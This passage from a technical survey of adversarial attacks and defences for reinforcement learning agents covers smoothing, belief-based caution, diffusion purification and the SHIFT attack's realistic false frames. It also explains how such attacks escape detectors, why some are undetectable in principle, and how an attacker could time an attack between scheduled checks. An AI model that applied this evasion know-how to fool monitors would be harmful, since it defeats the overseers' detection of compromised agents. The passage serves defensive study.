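The learned attacker may have failed because Humanoid's observation is so large, a difficulty PA-AD was designed to avoid. S-PPO did better against PA-AD on HalfCheetah, where its score fell from 5,140 to 2,648, while the undefended agent's fell from 5,371 to −412.

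### Adding robust training

S-DQN can use a robustly trained Q-network instead of an ordinary one. The denoiser can also be trained on attacked observations, which Sun and colleagues generated with the smoothed version of PGD. The table gives average scores over the three Atari games, on the scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.05. The attacks on the S-DQN agents take the smoothing noise into account.

| Agent | Clean | PGD | PA-AD |
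|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
| S-DQN | 0.989 | 0.377 | 0.442 |
| S-DQN with a RADIAL network | 0.929 | 0.735 | 0.669 |
| S-DQN with adversarial training | 0.945 | 0.450 | 0.552 |

Combining RADIAL with smoothing produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Under PGD, RADIAL alone scored 0.210 and basic S-DQN 0.377, but the combination scored 0.735. The denoiser may have left errors small enough for the robust network to tolerate, but Sun and colleagues didn't measure them.

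The averages hide some losses. The next table gives the lower of the two attacked returns for each game:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN | 18.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| S-DQN with a RADIAL network | 14.0 | 32.0 | 11,220 |
| S-DQN with adversarial training | 1.6 | 25.6 | 0 |

Adversarial training helped greatly in Freeway but nearly eliminated S-DQN's lead in Pong. It was more useful against smaller perturbations. At ε = 0.02, it raised the average score under PGD from 0.660 to 0.886, while the RADIAL network raised it to 0.932. Each result averages only five episodes, so small differences mean little.

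RADIAL wasn't the best training method to combine with S-DQN in every game. In RoadRunner under PGD, S-DQN scored 27,160 with a Q-network trained using Zhang and colleagues' 2020 penalty on changes in the action, compared with 13,020 with RADIAL. Sun and colleagues didn't test that version against PA-AD.

Training S-DQN took about 12 hours, and training RADIAL alone took 17. If the 12 hours cover only the denoiser, training the combination took about 29 hours. The RADIAL network doesn't have to slow the agent down during play, because it replaces the ordinary Q-network and the number of copies stays the same.

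For PPO, the choice of method combined with smoothing mattered even more. The table shows averages over Walker and Hopper at ε = 0.075. "Worst attack" is the lowest average score under any of four attacks. Each pair gives the figure without smoothing first, then the figure with it.

| Robust training | Clean | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.870 / 0.929 | 0.132 / 0.226 |
| Penalty on changes in the action | 0.800 / 0.840 | 0.266 / 0.604 |
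| WocaR, which trains for the worst-case return | 0.895 / 0.745 | 0.342 / 0.531 |
| ATLA, alternating with a learned attacker | 0.830 / 0.989 | 0.175 / 0.449 |
| RADIAL | 0.658 / 0.709 | 0.133 / 0.262 |
| PA-ATLA, alternating with PA-AD | 0.720 / 0.935 | 0.206 / 0.234 |

S-PPO worked best with the penalty on changes in the action, which raised the score under the worst attack from 0.226 to 0.604 and lowered the clean score by 0.09. RADIAL, which worked well with S-DQN, raised S-PPO's score under the worst attack by only 0.036 and lowered its clean score by 0.22. PA-ATLA added almost nothing under the worst attack. On Walker, it made S-PPO more vulnerable to the learned attacker, which lowered the return to 144, compared with 944 without PA-ATLA.

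Sun and colleagues trained each PPO agent 15 times but tested only a typical one against the learned attacker and PA-AD, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs. They also tested only basic S-PPO on Humanoid, so it is unknown whether the penalty would have prevented the fall to 265.

Smoothing added little to the running time of S-PPO. Each step on Walker took 0.0019 seconds with one copy and 0.0022 with five.

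### Training for smoothness without adding noise in use

An agent can also learn from the mathematics of smoothing and then act without noise. Ahmed tested this on four robots that share one policy and have to reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid. The basic version combined training on attacked observations with penalties on changes in the action. The extended version also rewarded a larger certified radius. The table gives the share of robots that reached their goals:

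| Policy | Clean | Worst of 21 attack settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 96% | 2.5% |
| Robust training | 97% | 59% |
| Robust training plus the radius term | 95% | 78% |

The last row is an average over three training runs, which ranged from 73% to 84% in the worst setting.

The radius term may not account for all of the improvement. It hardly changed the average certified radius, which went from 0.139 to 0.141. The extended version also had 50,000 more training steps, a larger share of attacked observations and a stronger incentive to explore. Running the same extra training without the radius term would show how much the term contributed.

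When Ahmed instead trained a separate policy to imitate the robust one while maximising the radius, the radius rose to 0.207, but clean success fell to 58% and success in the worst setting fell to 0.8%. Success probably fell because the new policy reached situations that its training examples didn't cover.

Since these agents act without noise, the certified radius doesn't apply to them, and their robustness can only be judged by attacking them. PGD should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM, but with ε = 0.20 and five random starts it left the ordinary policy's success at 72.5%, while a single FGSM step with the same budget reduced it to 2.5%. The PGD attack was clearly weak, and a better version might also lower the robust policies' scores.

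## Diffusion purification with a cautious policy, and the attacks that got past it

Smoothing guarantees an agent's action only against changes far too small to see. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) tried to defend against much larger ones. Their agents work out which true states could have produced an observation, then choose the action whose worst outcome across those states is best. On two Atari games, attacks that could change every pixel by up to 15 out of 255 brightness levels barely lowered the agents' scores.

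In November 2025 Sun and Zheng, now with two co-authors, published an attack that defeated the defence. The attack shows the agent realistic images of situations that aren't happening.

### Choosing the best worst case

An ordinary DQN agent takes its observation at face value and picks the action with the highest Q. Sun and Zheng's agent assumes only that the true state is somewhere within ε of what it observes:

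π(s̃) = the action a that maximises [ min Q(s̄, a), over all s̄ within ε of s̃ ]

This is called a maximin rule. Suppose the car's sensor reports a wall 12 metres ahead, and an attacker can shift the reading by up to four metres. The table gives Q for three of the possible true distances:

| Action | 8 m | 12 m | 16 m | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | −60 | 90 | 95 | −60 |
| Brake | 70 | 78 | 80 | 70 |

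An ordinary agent carries on because 90 is more than 78. The maximin agent brakes, and if the reading was accurate, it gets 12 points fewer than it would have by carrying on.

The agent can lower that price by using its history. It keeps a belief, which is the set of all true states that fit everything it has observed so far, and updates the set at every step:

1. After acting, it replaces each state in the set with the states that the action could have led to.
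2. After the next observation, it drops every state more than ε away from that observation.

If the car was at least 15 metres from the wall one step ago and covers at most four metres per step, it is now at least 11 metres away, which rules out the 8-metre case. Across the two distances left in the table, the worst result for carrying on is 90, so the agent carries on.

The true state always stays in the set, provided that the attacker keeps to the budget and the agent knows how the world moves.

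Sun and Zheng also proved a limit on how much value a simplified version of this agent can lose. The limit is proportional to ε but too loose to be useful. With γ at 0.99, it includes a factor of 19,900 and also grows with the number of possible states, which is enormous when the states are images.

### History for positions, purification for images

In the 2024 paper, Sun and Zheng describe history, purification and caution, but none of their agents uses all three. One combines caution with history, and another combines caution with purification.

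BP-DQN, the agent with history, is for observations made of a few numbers. A recurrent network looks at past observations and actions and proposes 30 possible true states, and the agent applies the maximin rule to those. Sun and Zheng tested it on a map ten units wide, where gold is worth 200 points, a bomb costs 50 and every step costs 1. The attacker could shift each coordinate by 0.5, the length of one of the agent's steps. These are the average returns under PGD:

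| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −53 |
| Caution without history | −71 |
| History without caution | 46 |
| Both | 176 |

The results varied widely between the ten episodes, except for the agent with both parts. Even so, this is one of the clearer cases where each defence depends on the other. Without history, the agent has to guard against too many possibilities, and a cautious policy keeps it from relying on a single guess about where it is.

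DP-DQN, the agent for Atari images, uses a diffusion model instead of history. The model learns from 30 clean episodes what real game frames look like. It then runs a few noise-removal steps on each frame the agent receives, which move the picture back towards something the game could produce. It makes four purified versions of the frame, and the agent picks the action with the best worst case over the four.

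This works because pixel attacks produce frames that the real game cannot. Pong has a white bar whose brightness is always 236, but PGD with a budget of 15/255 gives its pixels values between 221 and 251.

The table shows returns under PGD. The fast version of DP-DQN uses a compressed diffusion model that needs fewer steps.

| Agent | Pong, clean | Pong, 3/255 | Pong, 15/255 | Freeway, clean | Freeway, 3/255 | Freeway, 15/255 |
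|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on changes in the action | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
| DP-DQN, fast | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 |

Robust training scored slightly higher than DP-DQN at the smaller attack budget but collapsed at the larger one. DP-DQN scored a little lower without an attack, but its score hardly changed as the budget grew.

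The ablation suggests that nearly all of this came from the purifier. In Pong, under PA-AD at 15/255, caution alone scored −21, the purifier alone 18.8, and both together 19.3. The half-point difference over ten episodes could easily be chance. The test of caution alone was also rather unfair, because it replaced the purified frames with random ones from within the budget, which are full of noise and unlike anything the policy had trained on.

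It isn't clear whether any of the attackers took the purifier into account. During training, the simulated attacker computes its perturbation from the Q-network alone. Sun and Zheng don't say whether the attackers in the final tests did the same. Attacks that account for the purifier could change the results. For one image purifier that Croce and colleagues tested, such adaptive attacks turned a reported gain into a loss.

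Sun and Zheng describe DP-DQN as needing no knowledge of the attack budget ε, and they did use one trained policy for every budget. But they ran ten purification steps against the smaller budgets and 30 against the largest, and they also adjusted the fast version's settings to the attack. A real defender wouldn't know which attack was coming. Always using 30 steps might be reasonable, because Sun and Zheng found that extra steps didn't reduce the return.

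The extra steps slow the agent down. In Pong, DP-DQN processed 6.6 frames a second, compared with 502 for an agent trained with the penalty. The full version was therefore too slow for a live game that needs 15 decisions a second, but the fast version processed 93 frames a second. Training took between 43 and 50 hours, compared with 38 for the agent trained with the penalty.

DMBP, a defence that Zhihe Yang and Yunjian Xu published in the same year, uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the current state from recent observations. It passes the result to an already trained policy and does not train that policy to be cautious. Sun and colleagues tested DMBP on the Highway driving task in 2025. Under an attack that tries to change the agent's action as much as possible, it raised a PPO agent's return from 2.7 to 16.8. Without an attack, the agent's return was 23.3 on its own and 22.5 with DMBP.

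### Caution in training and caution in use

Sun and Zheng's agents assume the worst case both when they learn Q and when they choose an action. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) asked which of the two provides the protection. If worst-case training provided it, a trained agent could skip the slow search through possible states.

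Their variant, PB-GT, gathers experience under attack using the maximin rule, but it learns with the ordinary Q-learning update and then takes the action with the highest Q-value. They tested it on a five-by-five grid, where an attacker can shift the agent's apparent position by one square. The agent gains 10 points for gold, loses 10 for a bomb and loses 1 for each step. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

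They also swapped the rules, so that each learned Q was tested both with and without the maximin rule. These are averages over 500 training runs:

| Training | Rule in use | No attack | Attackers trained against that rule | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest Q | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Cautious | Maximin | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Cautious | Highest Q | −15 | −690 | −976 |
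| PB-GT | Highest Q | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | −732 | −611 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from applying the maximin rule when the agent chose an action. Cautious training without the rule did no better than ordinary training, and PB-GT did only slightly better. The slow search therefore can't be moved into training, at least not in this way.

The attackers in the fourth column could see the agent's belief when they faced the maximin rule. They reduced the fully cautious agent's return to −435, while attackers who couldn't see the belief reduced it only to −159. In 2024 Sun and Zheng had called an attack that exploits the agent's belief an open problem, but the one used here was a fairly simple learned attack.

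The return of −687 without an attack is also surprising. The agent's belief usually still contained three or four squares, some of them next to the bomb, and about 70% of episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. The agent did better under attack, when its belief narrowed further, to 2.5 squares on average.

One square is a fifth of the map's width, so this is a harsh test. On a continuous version of the map, with an attack budget of a twentieth of the width, the fully cautious agent earned 3.7 when it wasn't attacked and the ordinary agent earned 4.1. Under an attack that searched for the most harmful reading, the cautious agent earned 2.0 and the ordinary agent −20.8. When Venkatesh and colleagues removed the history but kept the caution, the return fell to −26.0, which is worse than with no defence and agrees with the 2024 ablation. The agent's belief relied on exact knowledge of how it moves,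 and a real robot would know this only approximately.

When no state fits both the history and the new observation, their grid agent falls back on trusting the observation. Such a mismatch would mean that the attacker had exceeded the budget or that the agent's model of the world was wrong. It never occurred in the runs they logged, because every attacker kept to the budget, so these tests couldn't show that the fallback is a weakness. Against an attacker who exceeded the budget, the agent would trust its sensors just when it had the best evidence against them, so raising an alarm would make more sense.

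### False images with no noise to remove

Sun and colleagues dropped the perturbation budget in their 2025 attack, SHIFT. They observed that pixel attacks rarely change what an image shows. Even at a budget of 15/255, a pedestrian on a crossing stays in place and only looks grainy. SHIFT instead uses a diffusion model to generate frames that show a different scene.

The attack has two versions, SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I. Suppose the agent is driving a car towards a crossing with a pedestrian on it. SHIFT-O makes the agent drive on by showing it the same street without the pedestrian, while SHIFT-I does so by showing it an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing.

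A purifier can't help much here, because it moves a picture towards the nearest realistic one, and this picture is already realistic. Caution can't help much either, because the maximin rule prepares only for the worst case among the four purified versions, and if all four show an empty crossing, that worst case has no pedestrian in it. Both layers depend on the truth being close to the observation, so a single false image can defeat both.

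Sun and colleagues define three properties that an attack can have:

- **Semantic change:** the closest picture that the environment could really produce is not the true one.
- **Fit with history:** the false picture could have followed from the frames the agent has already received.
- **Faithfulness:** over the last few steps, the frames the agent received stay within a set distance of the true ones.

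| Attack | Semantic change | Fits history | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

They call this a trilemma because every attack they know of achieves only two of the three. The trilemma is an observation about existing attacks rather than a theorem, and they leave open whether a better attack could achieve all three.

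Their measure of faithfulness is also fairly crude. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, SHIFT-I's frames in Freeway scored 0.990 and PGD's at 15/255 scored 0.746. By this measure, frames from an imaginary trajectory are closer to the truth than grainy frames from the real one. Most of a Freeway screen never changes, so the few pixels that show the cars have little effect on the score.

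To use SHIFT, an attacker has to know the true state at every moment, have a clean copy of the environment to train on, and be able to replace the whole image. This fits someone who has broken into the camera feed rather than someone who paints a road sign. Generating a frame took about 0.2 seconds on the researchers' workstation, which would be too slow for an Atari game at normal speed but not for a slower agent.

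Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the policy and the defences, and tuned the attack's strength separately for some of the defences. However, their published algorithm uses the agent's policy and value function to guide the attack and has no separate term for a purifier, so an attack designed around the purifier might do more damage.

### Freeway, Pong and simulated driving

These are average returns over ten runs when SHIFT attacked every frame. AirSim is a driving simulator in which the agent sees the view from a front camera.

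| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.2 | 12.2 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Penalty on changes in the action | 19.4 | 19.4 | −21.0 | −20.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | −14.0 | −20.6 | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 | 18.8 | 4.8 |

Without an attack, the ordinary DQN scored 34.1 in Freeway, 21 in Pong and 40.3 in AirSim.

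In the same experiments, DP-DQN still scored 29.0 in Freeway under PGD at 15/255. SHIFT-O lowered that to 21.8, far better than the undefended agent's 1.2. Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN scored 10.6 and the undefended agent 12.2, so the defence gave no protection. The pattern was the same in AirSim. In Pong, DP-DQN lost almost every point under both versions of SHIFT.

The defended agent's score of 21.8 under SHIFT-O is about what it would get by ignoring its observations and always walking forward, which scores about 21 by Sun and Zheng's 2024 figures. Under SHIFT-I, it did only half as well. PGD at 15/255 had changed 3% of the agent's actions, while SHIFT-O changed 23% and SHIFT-I changed 51%.

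SHIFT-O was much weaker when it attacked only the quarter of frames where the action matters most. DP-DQN then scored 28.0 in Freeway, close to its normal return, though it still lost in Pong with −9.2. SHIFT-I didn't weaken in the same way, and DP-DQN's Freeway score fell further, to 7.4. Comparing the two attacks at this setting is misleading, however, because SHIFT-I pushes the agent towards bad actions in only a quarter of the frames but replaces the others too, to keep the imaginary story consistent.

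In 2024 Sun and Zheng expected that defending against this kind of attack would require both history and purification. DMBP uses both, and under SHIFT-I it did better than DP-DQN in Freeway (19.2 against 10.6) but barely better in Pong and AirSim. History may not help when the earlier frames are also false, because the next false frame may be consistent with them. The DP-DQN in these tests may also have used history, since Sun and colleagues appear to count it among the history-based defences and give those a memory of four frames.

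### Detectors that missed the false frames

Besides measuring reconstruction errors with an autoencoder, Sun and colleagues tried three other detectors in an appendix.

Two of the detectors measure how far brightness has to move across the screen to turn one frame into the next. One raises an alarm after three unusually large movements in a row. The other, CUSUM, keeps a running total of small excesses, much like the sequential detectors for traffic signals. In Freeway, both detected every pixel attack at 15/255 but missed both versions of SHIFT, as well as PGD and PA-AD at 1/255.

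The paper lists each attack only as "detected" or "undetected", at one threshold setting per detector, and gives no false alarm rates. Stricter settings might catch SHIFT, but would probably also raise many false alarms. The average movement between frames was 0.89 for SHIFT-O and 0.84 for SHIFT-I, against 0.81 for PGD at 1/255.

The third detector, DIRE, recognises images made by diffusion models. Real photographs usually change more than generated ones when a diffusion model adds noise and then removes it. DIRE flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and Freeway, but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues suspect that steering the generator towards harmful frames makes its output less typical, so that it changes more, as a real image would. They trained the detector on ordinary generated frames. Training it on SHIFT's frames might well give a different result, but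 they don't report trying that.

### Attacks that no observer can detect

Better detectors may catch SHIFT, but some attacks are undetectable in principle. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) worked out when this happens by comparing how likely each whole sequence of observations and actions is with and without the attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions limits how well any detector can perform.

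Let f be the share of clean episodes that a detector flags, p the share of attacked episodes it flags, and κ the divergence. Then

f · ln(f/p) + (1−f) · ln( (1−f)/(1−p) ) ≤ κ

A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% can flag at most about 13% of attacked episodes when κ is 0.1. When κ is zero, it flags 1% of both attacked and clean episodes, so an alarm is no evidence of an attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with κ at zero a perfect illusory attack.

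They illustrate it with a world that lasts one step. It starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and the right action depends on which it is. An attacker who always swaps the two makes the agent wrong every time. But the agent then sees A in two thirds of episodes, which gives the attack away after a while. A more careful attacker does this instead:

- When the state is A, show B.
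- When the state is B, show A half of the time and B the other half.

The agent now sees A in ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ of episodes, as it should, but it is still misled two thirds of the time. With the rewards in the example, its expected return falls from 1 to 1/6. The attacker who always swaps reduces it to 0, so this attacker does less damage in exchange for staying hidden.

The attack works only because the starting state is random. If the start were fixed and nothing else were random, an agent that knew the rules could work out from its own actions what it should see, and any false observation would contradict that. Randomness allows more than one observation to be plausible, so an attacker can show the agent a false one without contradicting the rules. Streets have a lot of this randomness, since a pedestrian may or may not step out.

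This limit also applies to layered defences. Any number of detectors that read the same observations and actions can be treated as one large detector, so adding more can't overcome the limit. Adding a memory of past observations can't either, because the limit already covers whole sequences.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested attacks that were only nearly undetectable, using four simulated control tasks. A detector set to a 3% false alarm rate caught two older kinds of attack nearly every time but rarely caught the new ones. Ten people watched videos of the two simplest tasks. They found the older attacks suspicious but judged the new ones about the same as videos with no attack, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference.

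Robust agents weren't a good substitute for detection in these experiments. Randomised smoothing improved results under attack by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05 but only 15% at 0.2. Training against a learned attacker improved them by an average of 10% and 8% at the same budgets.

An attack that is detectable in the end may still be detected too late. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, use an existing result about how quickly any detector can react. They study attacks that change the agent's actions, not its observations, but the result is about detecting changes in general:

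average delay ≥ ln(T) ÷ I, approximately, when T is large

T is the average number of steps between false alarms, and I is the average evidence from each attacked step. If the detector is allowed one false alarm every 10,000 steps, ln(T) is 9.2. An attack that gives 0.5 per step could be detected in about 18 steps. One that gives 0.01 would take at least 920 steps to detect, or about a minute at 15 decisions a second.

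Russo and Proutiere also argue that limiting the size of a change doesn't make the change hard to detect. In Pong, for example, changing the white bar by a single brightness level produces an observation that is impossible in the real game. A very large change, on the other hand, can be undetectable if it looks like something that often happens.

A detector might still catch SHIFT-I by measuring how often the imaginary events occur. SHIFT aims for realistic frames that follow from one another, but it doesn't force whole sequences to be as common as they would be in normal play. According to Sun and colleagues, Franzmeyer and colleagues' own method doesn't scale to images.

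### A sensor the attacker doesn't control

The limits on detection assume that the attacker can alter all the information the agent receives, which is no longer true if the agent has an independent sensor. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a single true state is enough to expose SHIFT-I if it arrives before the attack has succeeded. For example, if the camera shows a car already past the crossing but a trusted distance sensor puts it 20 metres short, one of them must be wrong.

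SHIFT-O is harder to catch this way. It shows true frames whenever it isn't attacking, so a trusted reading at those times would match the camera. Even during the attack, the distance sensor would reveal no mismatch, because the car is where the camera shows it. Revealing a missing pedestrian requires a second sensor that can detect pedestrians, such as radar. The alternative is to look for sudden changes, since people don't normally vanish between two frames. Sun and colleagues say that an agent with enough knowledge of its surroundings might detect this, but that doing so is difficult in complex scenes. The two frame-to-frame detectors they tried did not detect it.

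They didn't test a check against a trusted state. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the sensors and the connections to them, but leave that to future work too. So we can still only reason about how much such a layer would add.

An attacker could exploit checks made on a fixed schedule. Suppose an imaginary drive needs 15 steps to cause a crash, and the car compares its camera with a trusted sensor every 20 steps. An attacker who knows the schedule can start just after a check and cause the crash before the next one. If the car checks at random, with a 1 in 20 chance at each step, it catches the attack in time in 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, of cases, and knowing this probability doesn't help the attacker avoid a check. Checking at every step would be better still, if the trusted sensor is fast and cheap enough.

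The second sensor also has to be independent of the first. Two cameras connected to the same compromised computer give no more protection than one. Some agents can use their rewards as the second signal. A Freeway agent that sees itself reach the far side of the road but gains no point has good evidence that something is wrong. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent can't check its rewards during use, which is realistic for most robots but not for every system.

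A belief-based agent could use a trusted reading directly by ruling out every state that contradicts it. If the attacker had shown the agent a long drive that never happened, this might leave no possible states. The agent would then have to discard its history, since the attacker fabricated it, and start again from the trusted reading.
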